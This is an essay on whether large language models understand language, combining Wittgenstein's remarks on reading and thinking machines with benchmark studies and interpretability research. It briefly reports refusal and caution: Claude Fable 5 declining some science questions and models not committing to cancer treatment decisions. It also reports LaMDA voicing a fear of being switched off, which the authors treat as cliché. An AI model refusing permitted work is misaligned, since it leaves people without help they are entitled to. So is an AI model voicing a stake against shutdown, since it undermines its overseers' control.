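A large language model is a program that has learnt from enormous amounts of text which words are likely to follow which, and uses this to write replies. Unlike the railway company's camera system, which can only report whose face it has matched, a language model can tell Daniel why his cheap ticket isn't valid before half past nine, reword the rule, and discuss whether it covers the 9.20 if that train is late and leaves at 9.35. Philosophers disagree about whether Wittgenstein's account of understanding allows such a program to understand what it writes. Wittgenstein never saw a language model, but he wrote about machines that read and about whether a machine could think.

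### Pupils and pianolas

In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein discusses reading to clarify what understanding is. He uses "reading" for activities such as saying written words aloud or playing from a score, and does not count understanding the text as part of it. A practised reader can read a newspaper aloud correctly while thinking of something else, and be unable to say afterwards what was in it.

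A beginner may say a printed word correctly only because he guessed it or knows the passage by heart. At that moment, he may have the same things going through his mind as a practised reader does. People then want to say the difference must lie in an unconscious mechanism or in the brain. Wittgenstein replies that these mechanisms are "only hypotheses", put forward to explain what people observe.

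He then imagines human beings, or creatures of some other kind, whom others train as reading machines. An untrained pupil looks at a written word and makes a sound that happens to be right. A bystander says that he is reading, but the teacher calls it an accident. The pupil goes on to get more words right, and after a while the teacher says that he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense here to ask whether the pupil had already read that first word, unless somebody supplies a definition, such as that the first word a pupil reads is the first of fifty he gets right in a row. The change was in the pupil's behaviour, and one word is too little to show it.

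Wittgenstein contrasts this pupil with a machine that turns marks into sounds, much as a pianola (a mechanical piano) plays from the holes in a paper roll. We could say that such a machine began to read only when somebody had wired certain parts together, and we could name the first word it read.

This difference affects what outputs can show. Suppose a loose part slips and the machine makes the right sound before anyone has connected the wires. An engineer can tell from how it is built that it did not read the word, and that it will read the next one once the wires are in place. The teacher has only the pupil's reactions and training to go on, but she knows that pupils who read fifty words correctly can usually read the fifty-first. Nobody can assume this of an unfamiliar machine. A music box and a pianola may play the same waltz, but the music box can play only the tunes on its cylinder.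 A listener has to ask for another tune or lift the lid to find out which one is playing.

A language model, like the pianola, is a machine that engineers built, but no engineer wired up a connection for the word "ticket". Training gradually adjusted the model's connections, and its developers find out much of what it can do by testing it, as the teacher does with her pupil. Asking which word it understood first would be as pointless as asking which word the pupil read first. But no one can tell from the teacher's experience with pupils how far a language model's success on fifty questions will extend.

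### What can be said to think

Bennett and Hacker relied on Wittgenstein's remark that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see or be conscious. He illustrates the idea by contrasting a stone, to which it is hard to see how anyone could think of ascribing sensations, with a wriggling fly, which presents no such difficulty. The remark concerns sensation, sight, hearing and consciousness, and doesn't mention understanding.

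Wittgenstein comes closer to the topic of understanding when he asks whether a machine could think. He responds by asking whether the human body is such a machine, since it comes as close as possible to being one. When an opponent insists that a machine surely can't think, he answers that this is not an empirical statement, because we say only of a human being "and what is like one" that it thinks. He adds that people also say it of dolls. But he had earlier said that children who ascribe pain to dolls are using the word in a secondary way, which would be hard to make sense of if people pitied only dolls.

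Wittgenstein had been stricter in the *Blue Book*. Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, quote a passage in which he says that "a machine thinks" seems "somehow nonsensical", as if someone had asked what colour the number 3 is. He denies that a thinking machine is like a machine for liquefying gas, which people might once have wondered about and later built. On a straightforward reading, he meant that whether a machine can think is a question about concepts, whereas whether it can liquefy a gas is a question for science. On what Livengood and Sytsma call a more nuanced reading, he noticed an urge to call the sentence absurd and wanted to know its source.

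Neither reading settles whether Wittgenstein thought machines could think, and an earlier remark seems to allow that they could. Nyiri, in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, quotes a notebook entry from 1930, "Thinking is the use of symbols", and machines do seem to use symbols. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, finds the later remarks more ambivalent than the early ones. In one of them, Wittgenstein calls Turing's machines "humans who calculate". Penco takes this as approval of Turing's idea of computing, in which a person works through a table of rules. Stuart Shanker, who thinks Wittgenstein opposed artificial intelligence, thinks he was stressing the difference between following a mechanical rule and mechanically following a rule.

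Penco describes an objection by Casey to treating Wittgenstein's remark about what is like a human being as proof that machines cannot think. If only human beings and things enough like them can think, and present machines are not enough like them, it follows only that present machines do not think. To show that no machine could ever think, one would need to know that none could ever be enough like a human being, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that in advance.

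What people count as sufficiently like a human being also seems to vary. Livengood and Sytsma asked different groups online whether a machine, a computer or a robot could think.

| Question | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Could a machine think? | 17 of 65 (26%) |
| Could a computer think? | 27 of 75 (36%) |
| Could a robot think? | 27 of 56 (48%) |

Only the difference between machines and robots was statistically reliable. Yet when asked, nearly everyone agreed that computers are machines, and everyone agreed that robots are. Earlier experiments had found that people are generally unwilling to say that a simple metal robot feels pain, but mildly willing if its hands are soft and fleshy. These results fit the example of the fly, since resemblance to a living body affects what people will say, but they don't show that people are right to be influenced by it.

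### The case that use is enough

Supporters of machine understanding can build an argument from Wittgenstein's own materials:

1. The meaning of a word is its use in the language.
2. To understand a word is therefore to have mastered its use.
3. A language model uses words correctly in conversations nobody planned, explains them, and corrects other people's mistakes with them.
4. So the model understands those words.

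Penco mentions several philosophers who have taken this side. Obermeier proposed in 1983 that understanding is a kind of performance, and in 2023 Gomes and Selman presented Wittgenstein as an inspiration for language models. The computer scientist Christopher Manning made a related argument in 2022, which Durt quotes at length in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*. Manning's example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one knows something of what the word means, and would know more if she had also heard one. Someone who has only been told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe also knows something, because she can connect the word with India, reeds and music. Manning concludes that understanding meaning consists in understanding such networks of connections, and that language models learn them.

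Wittgenstein's remarks also provide replies to some common objections. One objection is that nothing happens inside the model except arithmetic. But Wittgenstein denies that understanding is one of the things that happen inside a person, so the lack of an inner event of understanding doesn't count against the model. Another is that no images accompany the model's words. Wittgenstein says that imagining something is no more essential to understanding a sentence than making a sketch from it. A third is that the model merely reacts as it was trained to, but the same is true of the pupil in his discussion of reading.

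The weakest part of the argument is its notion of "use". Durt, Froese and Fuchs object in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* that Wittgenstein said the word "meaning" can be explained as use in a large class of cases, though not in all. He also meant more by "use" than how often words occur near one another in a collection of texts.

### The case that use is more than text

In an early example in the *Investigations*, a customer hands a shopkeeper a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", finds a colour sample next to the word "red" in a table, and takes out one apple of that colour for each number up to five. In the next example, a builder calls "Slab!" and his assistant brings one. Wittgenstein calls language and the actions that belong with it, taken together, the "language-game".

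A model trained on transcripts of everything that builders have ever shouted on building sites could predict that "pillar" will come after "slab", and it could write a convincing scene for a play. But it would never have fetched anything or had a wall to finish. Wittgenstein compares teaching someone a word to setting up a brake by connecting a rod to a lever. The lever is a brake lever only together with the rest of the mechanism, and on its own it may be anything or nothing. On this view, the transcripts contain the builders' words without the activities that give them meaning.

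Durt develops this objection by distinguishing co-text, the text around a word, from context, which also includes what people are doing and what they already know. Manning's listener learns from being told about an Indian oboe because she already understands "oboe" and "India". Even a baby who knows no words may understand some of what other people are doing, and learns words on that basis. A system with only co-text has no such starting point. Durt compares it to a person who knows how all the Chinese characters in a book relate to each other but not what any of them means.

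This is a good reply to Manning's example, but the Chinese book doesn't settle the matter. One can answer with the systems reply, that the whole system may understand even if the person doesn't. A model also has far more information than one definition, and the dispute is about whether enough relations between words can make up for the missing starting point.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) gives a version of the objection that doesn't depend on what the model has learnt. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment that other people can challenge. If a guard tells Ruth that her train leaves from platform two and it doesn't, she can ask why he said so, and he may have to apologise or answer to his employer. If a language model tells her the same thing, other people have to decide whether the answer is correct and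 take responsibility for relying on it. Fenoglio calls the criterion for making a commitment "not behavioral but positional". It depends on having a place in a practice where people hold one another to account, so even a perfect performance wouldn't satisfy it.

This may not exclude understanding. A toddler who fetches the red ball when her father asks for it understands "ball", although nobody yet holds her to her commitments. Fenoglio could reply that her family is already bringing her into the practice by correcting her and expecting more of her each month, but she still understands the word before she can answer for what she says. His argument therefore seems to apply better to asserting and promising than to understanding, and he treats whether language models understand as a secondary question.

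The more general claim, that a model lacks a life in which words matter, is harder to answer. Ruth cares whether the connection is late because she wants to get home, and the model has no such reason to care. People correct it by rating its answers during training, but a wrong answer doesn't disrupt any plans of its own. Still, people can understand words for practices in which they have no stake, as a historian may understand the rules of medieval dowries. But the historian already shares a great deal with the people who followed those rules, and the model's critics deny that it shares anything comparable.

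### Patterns that people have left behind

Durt and colleagues also deny that language models understand, but they reject the idea that text is form without any meaning. In their view, people's use of language leaves patterns in what they write, and a model reproduces meaning to the extent that it captures those patterns. They gave an early model, GPT-3, a question from a survey about people's experiences during the Covid pandemic. It produced a first-person answer about feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. The answer reads like a participant's, although it describes experiences that nobody had.

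Durt and colleagues compare such answers to a collage, which combines pieces of existing works into something new. They also compare language to a glove shaped by its speakers' hands. A person who speaks puts a living hand into the glove, whereas a language model moves the empty glove electronically. Their main example is LaMDA, a Google model that said it had a very deep fear of being switched off, which helped convince one of the company's engineers that it was sentient. They point out that a computer's fear of being switched off is a cliché, familiar from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and that confessing a secret fear is another.

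This explanation works well for reports of feelings. If many people have written about being anxious, a system could produce the same sentences without being anxious, so the sentences are poor evidence that it is. It is less persuasive for understanding. Durt and colleagues accept that people also recombine familiar phrases, often without much thought, so producing a collage cannot by itself show that a speaker fails to understand. An account of how a model produces its answers is also compatible with its having an ability, just as an account of Ruth's brain is compatible with her understanding the timetable.

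They therefore need their other claim, that text reflects only part of how people use language. That is true, but part of a word's use may be enough for a partial understanding of it. Durt himself says that nobody understands a word completely, and that a person can still use the word correctly in some contexts.

How much is missing probably depends on the word. Much of the use of "oboe" involves listening and playing, which text can only describe. But Wittgenstein's number series consist of written signs, and people show that they understand them by continuing them, explaining the steps and finding mistakes. A model that could reliably do all this would do most of what led Anna's teacher to say that Anna understood. This is the hardest case for those who think that a system trained on text can't understand anything.

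### Do the insides matter?

Wittgenstein's passages on reading give only limited support to the idea that, if understanding is not an inner process, it doesn't matter how a language model works inside. He says that the concept of reading is independent of any mechanism when he is discussing *living* reading machines, which can be human beings or other creatures. But for the machine that resembles a pianola, he accepts that its wiring determines when it began to read.

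Even when we judge whether a person can read, it can matter how they arrive at the words. Wittgenstein describes a man who pretends he can read Cyrillic by memorising a Russian sentence and reciting it with his eyes on the page. He sounds just like someone who can read that sentence, but a different one would expose him. If he had memorised a whole book, no sentence from it would expose him. Few people could memorise a long book, but a language model has processed far more text than any person could read, so testers have more reason to worry that their questions were already in that text.

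But an unusual method doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. In another example, a pupil copies print into handwriting using a table that pairs each printed letter with a written one. If he always writes *b* for A and *c* for B, he is still following the table in his own way. If he writes *n* for the first A, *o* for the next and *p* for the third, he is still following a rule. Wittgenstein asks where the line is between this and writing letters at random, but he doesn't draw one.

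Wittgenstein also considers an opponent who expects that better knowledge of the brain would let us see when "the reading connexion has been set up". He asks how the opponent knows that there is such a connection, and suggests that we may simply find this kind of account very convincing. We should be equally cautious about assuming that one part of a language model, or one moment in its training, will turn out to be its understanding.

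So a Wittgensteinian has reason to doubt that anyone will find understanding by looking inside the model. Looking is still useful, because it may reveal that the model copied its answers or that its method will fail as soon as the questions change. Either discovery would matter for the same reason as finding the answer sheet under the pupil's desk.

### Tools, conversation and robots

Suppose the railway company connects its language model to the booking system. Daniel asks for a later train, and the model finds a seat and changes his ticket. When he says he meant the other Newport, it changes the booking again. Someone who thinks correct use is enough for understanding would say that these additions extend what the model has mastered and give better evidence of it, but don't introduce a new kind of ability.

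They matter more to someone who thinks that use involves acting with other people. The model's words now have consequences that Daniel can see and correct, much as the builder can send his assistant back for another slab. Durt would be harder to satisfy, because he argues that a language model turns symbols into other symbols even when the symbols encode a video, so connecting it to a camera would not by itself give it the wider context that people have.

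This position would be harder to defend for a robot that worked alongside people. Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of artificial intelligence, used Wittgenstein to argue that nobody can program a form of life, meaning the shared activities in which a language is used. According to Penco, another philosopher replied in 1986 that dealing with robots might bring them into our form of life, and Sunday Grève has since written of "artificial forms of life". Dreyfus's argument seems weaker against a robot that learns from the people it works with than against one whose programmers try to write down everything it needs to know.

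Fenoglio argues that a robot body, however good, would not by itself give an artificial system a place among those who hold one another to account. If a robot delivered the wrong suitcase, its owner would still have to answer for the mistake. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that place.

His view is hard to apply to the builder's assistant. Wittgenstein asks whether someone who acts on the call "Slab!" in the right way doesn't understand it, and adds that this depends on his training. A robot might learn on building sites to bring a slab when the builder calls for one, ask which he wants when there are two sizes, and take back the wrong one when he shakes his head. It would be odd to say that it didn't understand the call, even if the builder's company, not the robot, paid for the slabs it dropped.

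## What do a language model's answers show about its understanding?

Most people test a language model by asking it questions and marking the answers, as examiners do with people. Suppose a railway company gives a model its exam for new ticket clerks, and the model answers all forty questions correctly. A person with that score would be ready to start work. Whether the company can conclude the same about the model depends on why the exam works for clerks.

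### What an exam assumes

The exam's forty questions cover very few of the situations a clerk will meet, but it works because people misunderstand ticket rules in only a few ways. Some clerks think "before half past nine" refers to the time a train arrives, and others think the rule also applies on Sundays. An examiner who knows these mistakes can write a question to catch each one, and a clerk who avoids them all has probably understood the rules.

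Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give this assumption an exact form. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives 1 to whatever counts as an instance and 0 to whatever doesn't. Call the correct interpretation *c*, and let *H* be the set of interpretations, right or wrong, that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions, *S*, for which this holds:

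if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose the only mistakes people make are thinking that the middle line has eight syllables or that any three-line poem is a haiku. An examiner could then test people's understanding with one question, by showing them a poem about a bus with lines of five, eight and five syllables. Only those who understand haiku would reject it. But a machine that accepts all poems about cherry blossom and no others would also reject it, and no examiner would think to test for that mistake because people don't make it.

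Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly. The term refers to the sham villages of the same name. Even then, a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should do about as well on more questions of the same kind. But the examiner can't assume that it will also do the other things a person with that score could do.

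A high exam score may not mean the same thing for a language model as for a person. In their framework *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues cite a result that put GPT-4 in the top tenth on the American bar exam. People who score that high normally have some legal experience and can handle new cases, but GPT-4 had no legal experience. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similar caution applies to moral questions, because good answers from a model don't show that it has the understanding or concern behind a person's moral judgement.

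### Right definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to explain what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it did so correctly. When they asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when they asked about those words, it recognised that they didn't rhyme. To find out how common this is, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether a model could use the concepts it had correctly defined.

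| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 27.5% | 23.5% | 33% |
| Write an example under given conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer does | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The published rate for the first task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the model's error rate on it, so that a model that only guessed would score 1.

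They also checked whether the models were consistent. A model wrote either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, and later had to say which it was. On average, the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but only 1.5% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. In a harder version, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and marked the answers, and their marks differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer.

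A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human comparison group. Students often memorise a definition for an exam and can't apply it, so a correct definition may not guarantee understanding even in people. The objection is serious because the study's argument depends on people and models failing differently. The researchers give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but these few examples don't show how often people would get the same questions wrong. The post also mocks the material on bias, 40 Reddit comments labelled by behavioural scientists, where some of the "errors" could be differences of judgement. The post is less reliable on the numbers, because it halves the error rates for all three tasks when the researchers had doubled only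 the rate for the first.

Some of the tasks may also measure abilities besides understanding. A person can know what a sonnet is and be unable to write one. Rhymes and syllables are especially hard for language models, which receive text without audio, in chunks that may not line up with syllables or rhyming sounds. A model that fails to rhyme may understand what a rhyme is but be wrong about how the words sound.

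Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but it helped only modestly. However, they then counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered ten further questions correctly. If the questions were independent, a model that was right 95% of the time would meet that standard only about 60% of the time. The study shows that these models' definitions were a poor guide to what else they could do, though the same may be true of many students.

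### The gap in newer models

All seven models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on 2026 models. Researchers using other tests have found related gaps in some of these newer models.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about human rights in everyday life, and a judge scored the responses from 1 to 5. Every model scored higher for grasping the situation than for reasoning about what it allowed people to do, with an average drop of 24%. Perhaps the second task is harder, for people too, but the drop was only 5% for the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol (from 4.41 to 4.17), compared with 28% to 37% for the four weakest.

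The gap can be far larger when the test concerns other people's minds. Suppose that Ruth's train is cancelled while she is asleep on a bench. A model may say correctly that she doesn't know about it, and then predict that she will wake up and go straight to the refund office. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a version of Llama, Meta's family of models, was right 99.4% of the time about what people in such stories knew, but only 27.5% of the time when it had to predict or judge their behaviour. On a second set of stories the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third a model called Qwen did better on behaviour than on what people knew. Interventions closed part of the gap, but the researchers warn that this doesn't prove that the model had the knowledge all along. This variation between sets of stories is a reason not to conclude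 from any one set that models can or can't understand minds.

A model's caution may also keep it from acting on knowledge it has. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes cancer cases in which models had the relevant medical knowledge but didn't commit to a decision, which happened in between 3.1% and 9.1% of cases, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, but only because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment. A model that doesn't commit may therefore understand a case as well as one that does.

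### A familiar problem with one detail changed

Another way to test whether a model has understood a problem is to alter the problem slightly. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes an example involving BERT, an early language model. BERT came close to human scores on a test in which it had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they rewrote the statements so that these words no longer helped, BERT did hardly better than guessing.

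Later experimenters also used a test from child psychology. Someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the child has to say what this person believes is inside. The right answer is chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent, and the right answer became popcorn. GPT-3.5, which could pass the original test, often failed the new one. Ullman concluded that such models probably don't understand other people's minds.

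Two later results make this less clear. In the first, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories about false beliefs, none of which could have been in GPT-4's training text, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In 2025, Pi and colleagues examined the mistakes that models made on Ullman's altered stories. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, many of these mistakes disappeared when the story stated that the person could see what was inside the transparent bag. A model that has only read about bags may not infer this by itself. So the original failure had at least two possible causes, and Ullman's stories were not enough to distinguish between them.

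*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that language models score high on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but that their scores still fall quickly when the test sentences come from a different source than the training examples.

### When the answers were in the training text

A model that saw the exam questions during training may remember the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. On a test of 100 questions with four choices each, a model that remembers 60 of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70, and the score doesn't distinguish it from a model that worked out most of the answers. Testers can write new questions, as the research assistant did, or use material that appeared after the model's training ended. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from recent competitions for this reason.

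The problem has affected one of the best-known tests of programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs in published software, and a model passes if its fix satisfies automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the test and announced that the test was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. They also examined the 138 problems that models most often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct fixes.

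Contamination makes a correct answer weaker evidence that the model can program, while a failure is weaker evidence that it can't if the checks are faulty. A pass on a problem with faulty checks is especially suspect, because the model may have memorized the specific repair the checks were written for.

Contamination makes a system without understanding more likely to pass. But it doesn't mean that every right answer is recalled from memory, just as a pupil who has seen last year's paper may still understand the subject.

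### One model, two scores

A model's score also depends on the software around it during the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness, the ordinary code around a model that writes its instructions, runs its tools and keeps its records. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives results for the model with two harnesses, published on the same day. The test consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model.

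The higher score suggests that Astra had often lost track of earlier moves when it got the lower one. Someone who saw only the lower score might instead conclude that Astra fails to understand more than a third of what it encounters in these games. But a harness can also solve part of the problem, so a tester has to find out what it contributes. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the standard harness to compare models, which is sensible because differences between harnesses would otherwise affect the comparison.

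*Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 were given the complete rules of a database and asked whether each of 100 database states was legal. The models often rejected states that the rules allowed. Letting a model run its own searches didn't solve the problem, because the checks it wrote left out parts of the rules. A program that turned the rules directly into checks judged every state correctly by itself. A language model connected to that program would also get every answer right, but its score would show only that it could use the program.

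Chen and colleagues therefore recommend saying exactly which system is supposed to understand, which could be the model alone, the model with its tools, or the model and a person working together. Their advice also applies to refusals. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 declines some scientific questions for safety reasons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores for it on a test of graduate-level science. It ranked second with 93.18% when another Claude model answered the questions it had refused, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as errors. Neither score measures what Fable 5 knows about science, because the first includes another model's answers and the second counts refusals as errors even if Fable 5 knew the answers.

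### What is a good score evidence of?

Even if a model does well on a test with none of these faults, researchers disagree about what that shows. In a 2022 survey of 480 people who work on language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer, drawing on that survey, described some researchers who thought such models were not the kind of thing that could understand, and others who thought the models had begun to form concepts like people's. Mitchell and Krakauer also raised the possibility that enormous systems of correlations might amount to a new kind of understanding, different from the human kind but as useful.

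Chen and colleagues divide the accounts differently, with the help of two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP has a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION calculates

*d* = ½*gt*²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time, and gets only 76%, because it ignores air resistance. On what they call an ability-based account, understanding consists in performing well. Someone who measures performance by that one test will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But an ability is usually wider than a test. If the table has entries for two seconds and three seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for two and a half, while EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres. Someone who holds an ability-based account can therefore favour EQUATION as well, by counting flexible performance on new cases. What remains difficult is deciding how far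 the ability extends, since doing well with stones doesn't guarantee doing well with feathers.

On a model-based account, a system understands a subject only if something inside it corresponds to that subject. EQUATION meets this requirement because its formula captures how distance depends on time. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable connections to the thing it models, and supports reliable predictions. He thinks trained networks often meet these conditions, but that their understanding falls short of a scientist's because it does little to unify what they know or explain it by simpler principles.

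On this account, answers can show that a system probably has an internal model, but only indirectly, and researchers have to examine the system's activity to check. One weakness of the account is that an internal model that did nothing would hardly be understanding. If a student's brain encoded Newton's law but she misapplied it every time, few teachers would say that she understood it. Freeborn avoids this problem by also requiring the ability to make reliable predictions.

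Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more radical claim in 2020. According to *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that a system trained only on the form of language, without physical or social interaction, can at best manipulate symbols. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate this kind of view with the word "tickle", which a person connects with a sensation but a model trained on text connects only with other words. If Bender and Koller are right, no answer from such a system is evidence that it understands, which would also follow from Searle's claim about programs.

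Evidence that models associate words differently from people gives this claim only limited support. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of things people and 21 models connect with abstract words. Patterns from different groups of people correlated at about 0.91, while the best models' patterns correlated with people's at only about 0.33. Larger models did not close the gap. But people blind from birth presumably connect some words with different things than sighted people do, and they still understand those words. Many recent models also learn from images and act through tools, so a claim about systems trained only on form does not directly apply to them.

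On a pragmatic view, which owes much to Dennett, the question is whether it is useful to say that a system understands. Someone playing against a chess computer predicts its moves best by supposing that it knows the rules and wants to win. Similarly, people may say that a model understands haiku if this helps them predict what it will do. Potemkin understanding matters a great deal on this view, because people naturally predict that a model that defines a concept correctly can also use it, and with GPT-4o that prediction often failed. Critics will answer that a false description can still produce useful predictions, as when sailors navigate by supposing that the stars turn around the earth.

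### Answers that should change a tester's mind

The railway company can learn more about its model by testing it on a newly invented rule, such as that passengers with ladders must use the last carriage except on Tuesdays. If the model applies the rule correctly, asks whether folding steps count as ladders, finds the mistake in a colleague's example and works out what would change without the exception, it can't be reciting. A shortcut that works for one of these tasks is unlikely to work for all of them, so success on several different tasks should raise confidence in the model's understanding more than success on a long run of similar questions.

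Asking two variants of a question also helps. One changes a detail that should alter the answer, such as the day of the week. The other changes the names and wording but keeps the original answer. A model that reacts to familiar phrases will tend to miss the first change or be misled by the second. If every question has two possible answers, a model that guesses will get both variants right a quarter of the time, and ten such pairs right about once in a million attempts.

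Mistakes are also informative. The pupil who took *n*² to mean twice *n* made the same mistake every time, and his teacher could describe and correct it. If the railway's model consistently treats Tuesday as the only day the rule applies, it has probably misread one word, and a single correction should fix all its answers. If it applies the rule to one ladder but not the next, and then rejects its own examples, the company has much more reason to doubt that the model has grasped the rule at all.

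A single failure should lower confidence in a model's understanding less than people often suppose. Keller and Eisenmann object to treating understanding as something a system either has completely or lacks, and point out that such abilities vary among people too. The tester can ask the question again after supplying the missing fact, giving the model somewhere to keep notes, or making clear that it may answer. If the mistake disappears, as it often did with the transparent bag, the model probably lacked something other than the idea being tested. If the mistake remains after all these changes, the company should not use the model at the ticket counter.

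## What does looking inside a language model add?

The railway company's tests cover only what its model writes. The company could also look inside the model, because its activity consists of numbers that researchers can record, change and recompute, which nobody can do with a clerk's brain. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which computations inside a trained network produce its outputs. One of its clearest results comes from a network that only does addition.

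### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network of the same general type as a language model to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, without giving it a rule for addition, and kept the rest for testing.

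A network could answer such questions by storing the answers, as a look-up machine would, or by working them out. At first this one stored them, and it soon got every training question right but did badly on the rest. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. It could not have stored those answers, because nobody had given them to it. Its outputs therefore showed that it no longer depended on a stored list, but not what it was doing instead.

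The researchers found that the network was placing numbers on circles. Take a whole number *k* and let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The number *a* then becomes the point at angle *wa* on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Adding two numbers means adding their angles, which the network can do by multiplying coordinates:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

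It then gives each possible answer *c*, from 0 to 112, the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*).

A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 55 + 71 and the answer 13, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, so the angle is 2π*k*, or *k* full turns, and the score is 1. Every other answer scores lower. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because 126 steps around the circle end at the same point as 13 steps.

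With only one circle, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. If *k* = 1, for example, 13 scores 1 and 14 scores about 0.998. The network used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. If all five counted equally, 13 would score 5 and 14 would score about −2.

Sines and cosines might appear inside a network without contributing to its answers, so the researchers tested this by ablation, removing part of the network's activity to see what changes. Removing five frequencies (values of *k*) reduced the network's performance to chance, whereas removing the other 95% improved it slightly. A stored list of answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should do it little harm.

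They also applied these tests to earlier stages of training. The circle method began to form after about 1,400 passes and gradually replaced stored answers on the training questions. The network's performance on new questions improved only after about 9,400 passes, as training removed the remaining stored answers, so checking its answers alone would have shown no progress for thousands of passes.

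*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the circle method as established for small networks and asks how training produces it. Large models are much harder to analyse. Nanda and colleagues point out that their analysis of a network with one simple task took a great deal of manual work.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that findings like this make it increasingly hard to maintain that language models only imitate patterns of words. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

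The first tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. The main example given is a pattern of activity that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The pattern became active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned it, in any of several languages. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

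The researchers found the pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very large stock. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that experts still debate how reliable this tool is, since some of the patterns it finds may be statistical artefacts. The bridge experiment makes that unlikely here, since it shows that the pattern can affect what Claude writes. But the researchers raised the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how much the pattern affects Claude's writing in an ordinary conversation.

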